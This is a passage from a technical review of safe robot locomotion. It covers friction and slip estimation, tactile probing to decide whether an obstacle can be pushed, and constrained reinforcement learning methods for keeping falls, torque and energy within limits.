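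These results show that a controller can make good use of an accurate friction estimate, but they are weaker evidence that a camera can supply one in an unfamiliar place. The simulated floors used materials that RS-Net had trained on. A friction coefficient of 0.5 is also a poor guess for ice, so a more cautious fixed value might also have prevented many of the falls. In the tests on the real robot, the lighting and starting position stayed the same, and Prajapati and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran.

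Clear ice is harder to identify. Prajapati and colleagues mention ice on asphalt as a surface that camera-based methods may mislabel, but RS-Net also starts from a colour image. If clear ice and bare asphalt produce nearly the same pixels, predicting a spectrum from those pixels adds no information that could tell them apart. Wet tile is a similar problem because a thin film of water can greatly reduce friction while changing little in the image except the reflections. For artificial turf, which was not in its training set, RS-Net predicted a spectrum with roughly the right shape but the wrong magnitude.

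*Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots* (2024) notes that people judge slipperiness imprecisely from gloss and roughness, and that no comprehensive dataset pairs images with friction. It proposes using a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to estimate friction for a learned controller. In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026), a Unitree Go2 learns to predict terrain properties from the slip and traction it has experienced at its feet, without surface names as labels. This could reduce the shortage of data, but the robot has to step on a slippery surface to learn about it.

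*CART* (2026) instead combines the camera with feedback from the legs to choose a walking robot's target speed and body height. It reports 22% better stability on unfamiliar outdoor terrain, and that feedback from the legs remained useful when visual information was missing.

### Inferring the ground from recent motion

A learned controller can adapt to slippery ground without estimating a friction coefficient. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced an influential method for this called Rapid Motor Adaptation. They trained the controller in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, a network compressed the true friction, load, motor strength and terrain height into eight numbers, which the walking policy received along with its joint readings. Reinforcement learning trained the network and the policy together, so the eight numbers came to represent whatever was useful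 for walking.

A real robot doesn't have access to the true values, so in the second stage another network learned to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of joint readings and actions. This is possible because a leg's response to a command depends on the ground and the load. The training data included walking guided by the network's own early, inaccurate predictions, so the network also learned from awkward movements.

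Kumar and colleagues transferred the system to a 12 kg Unitree A1 without further training. The policy chose new joint targets 100 times per second, and the second network updated the eight numbers 10 times per second. With plastic covers on its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In the run they plot, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and the eight numbers changed only after the slip began. The robot then recovered its rhythm, and the numbers continued to reflect the slippery surface.

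In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with Rapid Motor Adaptation and in 76.2% when the policy received the true values of friction and the other physical quantities. A version that estimated these quantities explicitly succeeded in 56.5%, less than the 62.4% for a single policy trained to cope with every condition. Kumar and colleagues conclude that explicit estimates are difficult and unnecessary for good walking. The 15 N example suggests one reason. When many coefficients fit the same readings, a network that must output one will often be wrong, even if the error doesn't affect the next step.

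An engineer can't read a friction coefficient off the eight numbers or use them directly to set a force limit, which is a drawback for safety. Among later systems, DreamWaQ combines an implicit description of the terrain with an estimate of the robot's speed, while Bridging Adaptivity and Safety estimates friction and load explicitly so that it can also assess safety, according to *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). A third, Adaptive Shielding, uses inferred physical parameters to check actions before the robot takes them.

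Implicit estimates are least reliable outside the conditions used for training. Kumar and colleagues trained with friction coefficients between 0.05 and 4.5 and tested in simulation between 0.04 and 6.0, so the tests included ground only slightly more slippery than in training. Steel on ice, at about 0.03, is below both ranges. *MILD* (2026) describes a learned controller for two-legged robots on soft ground and reports that it adapted to abrupt terrain changes that were absent from training. However, those experiments varied the stiffness of the ground, and the same policy may still fall when the ground becomes more slippery.

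*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) describes similar limits for a planner that uses a learned model of a robot's motion. In simulation, the planner handled an icy surface that was missing from its training data. But it could adapt only after reaching the new surface, and driving steadily in a straight line gave it too little information for a good estimate. It can also be less accurate when the new terrain's behaviour is not a combination of those it has learned.

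### How slip corrupts speed and position

Slip also affects the robot's estimate of its own motion. A robot without a camera or satellite positioning can track itself with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but small errors accumulate. The legs provide a correction. If v_foot is the foot's speed over the ground and v_rel is its speed relative to the body, the body's speed is

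v_body = v_foot − v_rel

Most estimators assume that a foot on the ground is still. If the body moves forward at 0.3 metres per second while the foot slides backward at 0.2, the foot moves backward at 0.5 metres per second relative to the body, and the robot calculates its own speed as 0.5. If it relied on that leg alone, its position estimate would be off by 2 metres after 10 seconds.

This error can also hide the slip. The robot calculates the foot's speed over the ground by adding the foot's speed relative to the body, −0.5, to its estimated body speed, 0.5, and gets zero. A cost based on slip speed would then stay at zero while the foot slid. Real estimators also use the inertial sensor and the other feet, so they can usually still detect part of the slip. The Rapid Motor Adaptation policy avoids one consequence of the error because it doesn't take body speed as an input. Model-based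 controllers that track a target speed, such as the one Prajapati and colleagues used, are more vulnerable to the error.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation*, add a learned correction to a standard estimator. A Kalman filter combines the inertial and leg measurements, and a neural network then adjusts the result based on how fast the feet seem to be slipping. They tested it on a robot with a learned walking controller. On a Teflon sheet with a friction coefficient of 0.10 to 0.15, the average position error was 0.260 m over 5 m of walking, compared with 0.506 m for the best alternative. The network doesn't update the filter's measure of its own uncertainty, so a controller would have no measure of how reliable the corrected position is.

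*TRACE* (Kong, Kim and Hwangbo, 2026) replaces the filter with a network that estimates motion directly from recent inertial and joint readings. A learned walking policy generated the simulated training data. On a powdered whiteboard with a friction coefficient below 0.3, the position error over a 32-metre round trip was 0.115 m, compared with 0.207 m for the best alternative. The training floors had coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2, with sudden slips at 0.3 to 0.4, so the network worked on a surface somewhat more slippery than any it had trained on. The network ran on recorded data, so its estimates did not affect how the robot walked.

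Both methods improved position estimates much more than speed estimates. On Teflon, Lee and Kim's method had a speed error of 0.423 metres per second, against 0.422 for the best alternative. On the powdered board, Kong and colleagues' method had an error of 0.067, against 0.069 for its closest competitor. Better position estimates help a robot navigate, but a cost based on slip speed depends on the body's speed at each moment, which these methods estimate almost no better than the alternatives.

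## Finding out whether an object can be moved

When an object blocks its path, a robot needs to know whether the object can move, whether this robot can move it without harm, and whether the robot has permission to move it. A cabinet bolted to the wall cannot move. A robot with poor grip would slide before it shifted a 50 kg box, even though the box is movable. A 6 kg container may be easy to push, but the site's managers may want a person to handle it because of what it might hold.

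### Navigation among movable obstacles

Planning researchers have long studied how robots can deal with blocked paths, a problem called navigation among movable obstacles. In *Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (2005), Stilman and Kuffner let a robot clear a path by moving obstacles instead of only looking for a way round them. They later noted that the search space grows exponentially with the number of movable objects. Even a simplified version with one movable obstacle is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

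Many of these planners start with a list of which objects can move. Zhang, Zhu and Kantaros (2026), in *Navigate or Relocate?*, describe a robot that learns a building's layout as it explores. It compares the shortest path around the movable objects it has seen with the shortest path if they were gone, and moves objects only if that opens a new route. It decides whether an object is movable by recognising its class and looking up that class in a list. *Manipulation Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete Contact Pushing* (2026) also assumes that the labels are known. A robot can use class labels to distinguish a box from a wall, but not to determine whether the box is empty or full.

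*Hierarchical Decision Theoretic Planning for Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (Levihn, Scholz and Stilman) describes a planner that allows for unreliable perception and control by planning over uncertain outcomes. Such a planner still needs evidence about whether each object can be moved, and for a closed box most of that evidence comes from touching it.

### A nudge before the push

*Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a brief push to estimate a container's mass before the robot decides whether to clear it away. The robot is a four-legged Unitree B1 with an arm and a force-sensing fingertip. The fingertip approaches the container at 3 cm per second until it makes contact, rests for 0.3 seconds, then advances 4 to 7 cm at 10 to 25 cm per second, pauses for another 0.3 seconds and retracts. The whole probe typically takes 2.6 seconds.

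A neural network called TacPhys estimates the mass from the sequence of forces, optionally with camera images and arm movements. Li and colleagues trained it by supervised learning, using examples with known masses from about 49,000 pairs of simulated nudges on containers of 0.5 to 15 kg. Mass was independent of size and appearance, so the network could not learn to predict it from them.

The robot may push a container if its estimated mass is 3 kg or less. Otherwise the robot takes a detour or, if there is none, asks a person for help. The 3 kg limit represents a site's handling rule, which is separate from the limit on what the robot can push. In the main simulations, however, Li and colleagues set both limits to 3 kg, so any attempt to push a heavier container broke the rule and failed.

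A conventional planner then checks whether an allowed push is worthwhile. If p is the probability that the container is too heavy, the robot pushes only if

(1 − p) C_push + p (C_fail + C_detour) < C_detour

where each C is a cost in time or effort. Suppose a successful push costs 10 seconds, a detour 40, and a failed push 6 on top of the detour that follows. By this test alone, the robot should push unless the container is more than 83% likely to be too heavy. The separate 3 kg rule prevents that, much as a limit in a CMDP prevents a large reward from paying for extra harm. But the rule uses only the estimate, so a container estimated at 2.9 kg passes even though the planner's own error model makes it almost as likely as not to exceed 3 kg.

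A second nudge, usually on an adjacent side of the container, can help in such cases. In one version, the robot nudges again only when the first estimate is close to the boundary. In a stricter version, it always nudges twice and pushes only if both nudges indicate a light container.

No part of this system uses reinforcement learning. TacPhys is a supervised model, the 3 kg rule is fixed by hand, and a planner computes the route.

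### Results in simulation and on the robot

A simpler method is to record the largest force during the nudge and reject any container above a threshold. Li and colleagues tuned this method and TacPhys to authorise about 3% of heavy containers on validation data. On new simulated containers, the peak-force threshold wrongly rejected 28.7% of the light ones, compared with 5.5% for TacPhys. TacPhys was slightly more permissive, authorising 3.3% of heavy containers compared with 2.6%, but this explains little of the gap. When both methods were matched at 3% on the test data, the threshold wrongly rejected 27.8% of light containers and TacPhys 6.0%.

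Peak force is a poor measure partly because it includes the force that accelerates the container, which depends on how the fingertip moves. Fitting a simple equation to separate this force from the steady resistance reduced missed pushes to 16.5%. Giving the peak-force method the true friction coefficient barely helped, with 27.2% still missed.

Li and colleagues also simulated ten patrols through each of 300 layouts, with about six containers blocking each route. The robot could reuse its earlier estimates.

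| Policy | Heavy containers authorised | Path saved compared with always detouring |
|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 0% | 0% |
| Push and see what happens | 55.5% | 5.6% |
| Judge by appearance | 55.5% | 5.1% |
| One nudge, camera only | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| One nudge, camera and force | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Two nudges that must agree | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Know the true mass | 0% | 6.8% |

The robot that pushed containers to find out what would happen saved more distance than the one that required agreeing results from two nudges, but it approved pushing a share of heavy containers more than fifty times as large. Judging the policies by path length alone would therefore favour the more dangerous one. The camera did well because it recorded how the container moved during the nudge, so most of the improvement came from nudging the container at all, and measuring force added a smaller benefit. Requiring the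 two results to agree also made the robot miss 27.2% of the useful pushes it could have made.

Reusing estimates saves time but requires detecting when a container has been replaced. The simulator supplied this information to the robot. In a separate test, the share of heavy containers authorised rose from 3.3% to 16.9% when the robot missed every replacement, and stayed at 3.3% when it probed each container again on every visit.

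The real-robot test was much smaller. The standing robot probed two identical-looking boxes, weighing 1.47 kg and 5.30 kg. It probed each box five times on carpet and five times on plastic. It used a simpler rule than TacPhys, averaging the peak forces from two nudges and rejecting the box if the average exceeded 14 N. Li and colleagues had calibrated this threshold on other containers. The robot made 15 of 20 decisions correctly. It wrongly accepted the heavy box twice on plastic and wrongly rejected the light box three times on carpet. A robot that always detoured would have been right ten times and never accepted the heavy box. Separate thresholds for the two floors would have given 19 correct decisions, but Li and colleagues fitted those thresholds to the same 20 trials.

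TacPhys would have done worse, because it would have authorised moving the heavy box every time. From recordings of these trials, it estimated the light box at 0.8 to 1.9 kg and the heavy one at 1.3 to 2.4 kg. Li and colleagues attribute these estimates to the fingertip, which could not distinguish between masses above about 4 kg. In an earlier set of recordings, with lighter containers of up to 2.82 kg, TacPhys's average errors were 0.28 to 1.07 kg.

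Those earlier recordings give some support for requiring two nudges to agree. With a calibrated threshold on the rise in force, the robot would have authorised heavy containers in 8 of 47 trials. With the agreement rule, it would have authorised one and deferred 14. The recordings cover only seven containers, so the improvement could be quite different with others.

### Why a nudge can't fully separate mass from friction

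The errors on carpet and plastic follow from the mechanics. For a straight push on a level floor, the equation of motion is

F − μ m g = m a

where F is the pushing force, μmg is the friction under the container and a is the container's acceleration. *Joint Inference of Kinematic and Force Trajectories with Visuo-Tactile Sensing* (2019) describes a push as quasi-static when it keeps an object moving but does not accelerate it. The term on the right is then zero and F equals μmg, so the force reveals only the product of mass and friction.

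A 3 kg container on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 resists a push with about 17.7 N, as does a 6 kg container on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3. A slow nudge therefore gives the same reading for both, although the robot is allowed to push only the lighter one.

In *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, Song and Boularias (2020) used a robot arm to slide unfamiliar objects across a table. Several combinations of mass and friction could explain the observed motion, so their program gives each a probability. These combinations predict much the same motion on a flat table, but different results when part of the object hangs over the edge. The program can use the probabilities to plan a sequence of pushes that succeeds under most of the likely combinations. It can also choose the next exploratory push by finding where their predictions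 differ most.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on which quantity the robot needs. The risk of sliding feet or stalled motors depends mainly on the force needed to move the object, which the robot can measure fairly directly with a nudge. A rule in kilograms depends on mass alone, as does the force needed to slow a freely rolling or sliding container at a given rate, apart from any help from friction.

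The robot gets more information about mass when it accelerates the containers harder. At 2 metres per second squared, the 3 kg container requires another 6 N and the 6 kg container another 12 N. At a tenth of that acceleration, the extra forces are only 0.6 N and 1.2 N. In the real-robot trials, changing the floor shifted the readings by about 30%. On a reading of 17.7 N, that would be about 5 N, enough to hide the 0.6 N difference between the containers.

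Li and colleagues calculated how well a program could estimate an object's mass if it knew the exact resistance but not the friction. Their reference estimator is Bayes-optimal, meaning it makes the best possible estimate from the resistance and from how common each mass and friction coefficient is in the simulation. Its average error was 0.639 kg, all of it due to the unknown friction. The simulated coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, so a resistance of exactly 17.7 N could come from any mass between 2 and 6 kg.

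The best version of TacPhys had an average error of 0.652 kg, and replacing its network with either of two other designs made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the main limit on accuracy is missing information about friction, not the size of the network. An error below the reference value is possible, because TacPhys can also use acceleration and the container's observed motion.

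The reference also assumes that the floor resembles the simulated ones. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.15, a 12 kg container would resist with the same 17.7 N, so slippery floors make heavy containers seem light. Real containers showed the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. The force rose by an average of 8.1 N for a 1.76 kg box but only 6.9 N for a 2.46 kg box. When Li and colleagues lowered the boundary to 2 kg, TacPhys authorised the container in 12 of the 18 trials where it exceeded that limit.

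### Making the probe safe

Nudging also brings the robot into contact with an unknown object, so it needs its own safety limits. Li and colleagues consider only containers that the site allows the robot to nudge. Their controller stops the arm near its joint limits, and an operator can take over if a probe goes wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which objects are safe to touch before the robot can test whether it can push them safely.

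A fixed object is a particular problem because the arm keeps pushing against it. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a command to move 7 cm into a wall produces 70 N. A 3 kg container on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.9 needs only about 26 N to keep moving, so the robot could stop a slow probe at a much lower limit of 30 N and treat anything that had not moved as too heavy. This would also limit the harm from nudging something fixed. Slower nudges reduced accuracy only slightly in the simulations, from 95.5% of decisions correct for the main version of TacPhys to about 94% for versions trained on gradual pushes.

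On ice, the robot may slide before the object moves. A 50 kg robot whose feet have a friction coefficient of 0.03 can push with only about 15 N. If it pushed a bolted cabinet, the force would stop rising at about 15 N, the same reading as for pushing a 2.5 kg container across a floor with a coefficient of 0.6. A program that used only the force reading could misclassify the cabinet as light enough to push. The robot would have to check for foot slip before using the reading.

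### Planners that learn from a failed push

*Pushing Through Clutter With Movability Awareness of Blocking Obstacles* (Weeda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) treats movability as a scale instead of a yes/no label. Its planner, SVG-MPPI, favors routes past lighter objects. It then simulates many possible movements in a physics engine and chooses ones that make progress with little contact force. It uses no reinforcement learning and assumes the objects' masses are known.

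In 50 simulated rooms, with a push limit of 30 kg, the robot reached the goal in 54.5% of runs. With two planners that used yes/no labels, it reached the goal in 49.1% and 50.9% of runs, only two or three fewer runs. The difference in force was larger. Total force averaged 97 kilonewtons (kN) over successful runs, compared with 165 and 175 kN for the other two planners, although one of those averages was very uncertain.

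SVG-MPPI can also correct a wrong estimate of an object's mass. If the robot spends 30 seconds almost stopped, moving much more slowly than commanded, or spinning its wheels in place, the planner marks the object as unmovable and finds another route. Those 30 seconds are more than ten times as long as a typical nudge. Spinning wheels may also mean the floor is slippery, in which case the planner would wrongly record a movable object as unmovable.

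*Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (Stan, Bezerra and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test that doesn't require knowing any masses. The planner initially treats most obstacles missing from its map as light. It labels the nearest obstacle heavy if the robot slows while pushing, and impassable if the robot stalls. In simulated tests with a single obstacle, and only 20 trials per setting, the labels were correct in 100% of trials for light objects, 70% for heavy ones and 95% for unmovable ones. In a corridor, also with 20 trials per setting, accuracy for heavy objects fell to 60%.

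Stan and colleagues note that speed alone sometimes fails to distinguish a difficult push from careful driving, and they plan to add measurements of motor effort. Their method cannot enforce a rule against pushing heavy objects, because the robot has to try moving an object before it can classify it as heavy.

### Learned pushing policies

Researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning for the next step, moving an object once the robot has decided to push it. In *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator*, Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train two policies for a simulated Fetch, the same robot as in the physical-work experiments. One policy sets where, at what angle and how fast to push, and the other controls the arm and base. A separate network, trained by supervised learning, estimates the object's mass, friction and centre of mass from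 recent motion.

With these estimates, the robot succeeded in 85.3% of 150 trials on one map with six obstacles, compared with 64.7% without information about the objects' properties and 87.3% with the true values. This doesn't show that the network could separate mass from friction, because the policy may need little more than their product for a steady push. Yang and colleagues assume that every obstacle is movable, with a mass of roughly 5 to 30 kg, so their policies weren't trained on objects such as a bolted cabinet. They leave unmovable obstacles to future work.

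*Interactive Navigation for Legged Manipulators with Learned Arm-Pushing Controller* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned pushing policy on a real four-legged robot. The policy, trained with PPO on simulated objects weighing 0.5 to 3 kg, controlled the arm, while a conventional planner chose the route. In further simulations, the arm succeeded in 76% to 92% of trials, depending on the object's size, shape, mass and friction. The real robot reached its goal in 58.2 seconds on average when it could push obstacles aside, and in 113.5 seconds when it had to go around them. However, the robot treated every obstacle missing from its map as movable, so the policy never had to decide whether to push.

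The reward can make this omission risky. *VOFA* (2026), which describes a pushing policy for humanoid robots, lists four main rewards: for reaching the object with both hands, moving it towards the goal, keeping it in view and lining up with the goal. A robot leaning on a fixed box could keep earning all of these except the reward for moving the object, unless other parts of the training discouraged it. Like the physical-work cost, these four terms do not heavily penalise a failed push.

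In experiments with two pushers, *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) discouraged excessive force by ending an episode in failure if either pusher exceeded 75 N. This works like a penalty equal to the reward the robot would have earned in the rest of the episode, so it is harsher early in an episode than near the end. It does not limit how often the policy may exceed 75 N. Dadiotis, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic object goal pushing with mobile manipulators through model-free constrained reinforcement learning*, instead trained a policy to push objects of uncertain mass and friction with constrained reinforcement learning, which treats such limits as explicit constraints during training.

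## Training a policy under a limit on cost

Ordinary algorithms such as PPO can only maximize a single score, so most methods for solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) convert the limit on cost into a form that PPO can use.

### An adjustable penalty

The most common method subtracts a penalty for cost, but lets the training program set the size of the penalty. If J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the program looks for the policy with the highest value of the Lagrangian:

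L = J_R − λ (J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. It works as a price, in reward points per unit of cost. The program improves the policy at the current price, measures the cost, then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here α is a step size. Suppose the limit is 0.05 falls per episode, α is 10, and the robot averaged 0.12 falls per episode in the last batch of episodes. The excess is 0.07, so λ rises by 0.7. If the robot averages 0.02 in the next batch, λ drops by 0.3.

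Whether 0.7 is a large rise depends on the reward. In the earlier wet-floor example, a fast gait earned 100 points and ended in a fall 40% of the time, a slow gait earned 80 and ended in a fall 5% of the time, and standing still earned nothing. With a limit of 1% and a step size of 10, λ takes about 15 updates to reach 57, where the slow gait becomes the better choice. The slow gait exceeds the limit by only 0.04, so λ then rises by 0.4 per update and takes about 3,900 more updates to reach 1,600, where the slow gait scores no better than standing still. The robot exceeds the limit throughout these updates, but with a fixed penalty of 1,000 points per fall it would never meet the limit, because the slow gait would always score better than standing still.

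### Why the multiplier oscillates

In this example λ never settles. When λ is just below 1,600, the slow gait scores best and λ rises by 0.4. When λ is just above 1,600, standing still scores best, the robot never falls, and λ drops by 0.1. The robot therefore walks in one update out of five. Its fall rate averages exactly 1% across updates, but an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either a robot that falls 5% of the time or one that doesn't walk. The mathematical solution is a policy that picks the slow gait at random in a fifth of episodes, but few engineers would want that policy.

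Neural networks change more gradually than this, but they oscillate for another reason. The multiplier λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising while the fall rate is over the limit, even if the policy is already improving. By the time the fall rate reaches the limit, λ is too high, and the robot becomes overcautious until enough updates below the limit bring λ down. Random variation adds to the swings. If the true fall rate is 5%, the measured rate in a batch of 100 episodes will typically be between 3% and 7%, which moves λ by about 0.2 in either direction.

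Huang and colleagues tried three step sizes for the multiplier, from 0.001 to 0.1, when they trained the small humanoid BRUCE to walk within an energy limit. Energy use fluctuated at first with all three, then settled near the limit. With the smallest step size, the multiplier responded slowly and the robot used more energy early on.

The multiplier was harder to manage in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023). The simulated robot earned a reward of only 1.69 with one starting value, but 23.68 with a lower starting value and the same step size. The two studies may differ because of their limits. Lee and colleagues set theirs to zero, and the cost can't go below that, so the multiplier could only rise. With an energy limit above zero, the multiplier can come down again.

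### Limits, penalties and barriers

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit before each update. The program predicts how a small change to the policy would affect both reward and cost, then takes the most rewarding small step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the program takes a step that lowers the cost. The prediction has the form

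J_C(new) ≈ J_C(old) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ)

where A_C, the cost advantage, is the extra future cost of an action compared with what the policy usually does in the same state. The average covers states that the old policy visited, so the prediction is reliable only while the new policy behaves much like the old one.

CPO's theory bounds how far one update can overshoot the cost limit, provided the estimates are accurate, but it does not rule out overshooting. Small errors in the estimates matter. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the average advantage by 100, so an error of 0.0005 per step shifts the predicted total by 0.05, which is the entire limit in the first example. CPO also needs a lot of computation to work out how the policy responds to changes in the network's weights. Lee and colleagues left CPO out of their comparison for that reason, and Huang and colleagues note that it scales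 poorly to several constraints.

Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) is a simpler method that subtracts κ × max(0, J_C − d) from the PPO score. Cost has no effect below the limit d, and each unit of cost above it lowers the score by κ. The best policy meets the limit if κ is high enough, but the designer doesn't know in advance how high κ must be. On the wet floor, it would have to exceed 1,600.

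Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) uses a barrier instead. It adds log(d − J_C)/k to the score, which drops steeply as the cost nears the limit. With k = 20 and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, the barrier has the same effect as a penalty of 1.25 points per fall when the robot falls in 1% of episodes, and 50 points per fall when it falls in 4.9%. This keeps a safe policy away from the limit, but the logarithm is undefined when the cost is over the limit, as it is for an untrained robot. Lee and colleagues had to add a separate rule to bring the cost back down. They also report that Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used a modified barrier method to train walking controllers for several robots with different bodies.

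Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) improves the reward while the policy is within the limit and reduces the cost while the policy exceeds it, so it doesn't need a weight to trade cost off against reward. Huang and colleagues found that this switching made training unstable on their humanoid.

### A comparison on four-legged robots

Lee and colleagues compared these simpler methods on a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, walking on flat ground. Its joint speeds had to stay below 6 radians per second. They also tested FOCOPS, which calculates an improved policy directly and then fits the network to it.

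| Method | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| P3O with normalised costs | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| IPO with normalised costs | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 |

Most of the constrained policies lost little reward and almost never broke the limit. The figure of 533 shows only what happens when training ignores joint speed, since this version of PPO had no penalty for it. The ranking among the best methods is uncertain, because the results come from the best runs after tuning and the violations varied by more than the gaps between methods.

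The clearest difference was in tuning P3O's weight κ. Lee and colleagues had to raise it from 1 to 120 to cut violations from about 62 to 1 per episode. After they rescaled the reward and cost advantages to comparable sizes, a weight of 1 worked on the first attempt.

The definition of cost also changed what the robot learned. When each step with any violation had a cost of 1, the robot broke the limit 0.53 times per episode. When the cost was the square of the excess speed, it broke the limit 2.77 times, but by smaller amounts. A designer therefore has to decide whether many small violations are worse than a few large ones.

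Lee and colleagues then tested normalised P3O on a real robot with wheels on its legs, comparing it with PPO that used ordinary penalties for breaking the limits. To leave a buffer for the sim-to-real gap, they set the limits at 6 radians per second for joint speed and 75 newton-metres (Nm) for torque, although the motors could reach about 8 radians per second and 100 Nm. On a 20 cm block, the robot slowed before stepping down under the constrained policy but sped up under the penalised one. Under the constrained policy, it still exceeded the joint-speed limit in two short peaks but stayed within the torque limit. Lee and colleagues describe these differences but do not count violations over repeated trials. The published version of the study, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

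### Violations as early termination

Many training programs end an episode when the robot falls, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to other constraints. Ending the episode at any violation failed completely, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of the more than 60 constraints and never earns any reward to learn from.

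Their method, constraints as terminations, instead reduces the current and future reward by a fraction δ:

δ = p_max × (violation ÷ largest recent violation)

The ratio cannot exceed 1. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, the largest δ applies. Suppose a joint exceeds its 3 Nm torque limit by 0.5 Nm, the largest recent excess is 2 Nm, and p_max is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625. If this continues for ten steps, later rewards count for about 52% of their usual value. The simulated episode continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

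The method needs only a few extra lines of code and no extra value function, but it doesn't let a designer set a limit such as one fall per hundred episodes. The designer sets p_max, and the resulting violation rate depends on the task. Rewards must also be positive, because otherwise the robot could increase its total reward by losing future rewards. The largest recent violation changes during training, so the same excess torque can be penalized more or less heavily at different times, as with the running scale for physical work.

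In simulation on flat ground, four policies trained with Chane-Sane and colleagues' method broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 8% for their version of normalised P3O. Lee and colleagues got much better results with P3O, but the two studies used different robots, constraints and cost functions, and Chane-Sane and colleagues were testing P3O as a rival to their own method.

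Researchers trained separate policies that also received a height map of the terrain, then transferred them without further training to a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. The robot crossed stairs, a slope and a platform in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Walking sideways on stairs, it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts, often because it did not move. Making the speed command a constraint too doubled that success rate to 85%, but raised average torque violations across all the obstacles to 1.7%. Standing still kept the robot within its limits without completing the task, so a low violation rate means little without the success rate.

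### An energy limit on a humanoid

Huang and colleagues limited BRUCE to 60 J per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 W, and also limited how much its left and right steps could differ. They chose 60 J by training with limits from 20 to 100 J and keeping the lowest that still allowed stable walking. An engineer can therefore set a limit in physical units but may still need several training runs to find out which limits the robot can meet.

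A simulation study compared four methods over ten training runs each. PPO with a multiplier met the energy limit and kept the robot upright. P3O did too, but learned more slowly. With IPO, a low weight failed to enforce the energy limit, and a weight ten times as high made the episodes shorter.

Huang and colleagues measured motor power on the real robot in ten 10-second runs at about 0.12 metres per second. It averaged 1.75 W with the constrained policy, 3.91 W with ordinary PPO and 9.12 W with a model-based controller. The constrained policy used about a fifth as much power as the model-based controller. The figure of a sixth that they highlight comes from a graph of a single run. In simulated push tests, the constrained policy withstood disturbances about as well as PPO, so using less power did not obviously worsen the robot's balance.

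Training was harder with three more limits, on self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot clearance. Episodes became much shorter, and none of the methods tested met the self-collision limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid has fewer safe ways to move than a four-legged robot, and that costs of very different sizes are hard to learn together. Separate limits on slipping, motor heat and falls, which the earlier comparison of cost signals supported, might run into the same problem.

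### Slip limits in the controller

A multiplier discourages slipping during training but can't prevent a slip when the robot is in use. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts its limits into the controller that carries out the policy's commands. On the Elspider-Air, a six-legged robot weighing about 30 kg, the policy proposes joint positions, and the controller uses a physics model to calculate motor torques 500 times per second.

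The follower first satisfies the laws of motion and the limits on torque and joint angles, then tracks the policy's commands as closely as those allow. Its next priority is to keep the standing feet still and their sideways forces within what the ground can support, using a learned estimate of friction. Wang and colleagues applied only the hard limits, such as torque, during training and added the slip limits when the robot was in use, so an engineer can adjust them for a new floor without retraining the policy. But the slip limits rank below tracking, so the follower violates them when the two conflict.

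Wang and colleagues counted hazardous events in ten simulated trials on a slope and ten on stairs. They defined a hazardous event as a slip of more than 4 cm, a torque above 20 Nm or a collision between joints.

| Controller | Slips | Collisions | Excess torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary learned policy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy with follower | 1 | 2 | 0 |

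The model-based controller had the fewest events but could not climb the stairs. Compared with Rapid Motor Adaptation, the follower prevented only one slip. Most of its advantage came from avoiding collisions and excess torque.

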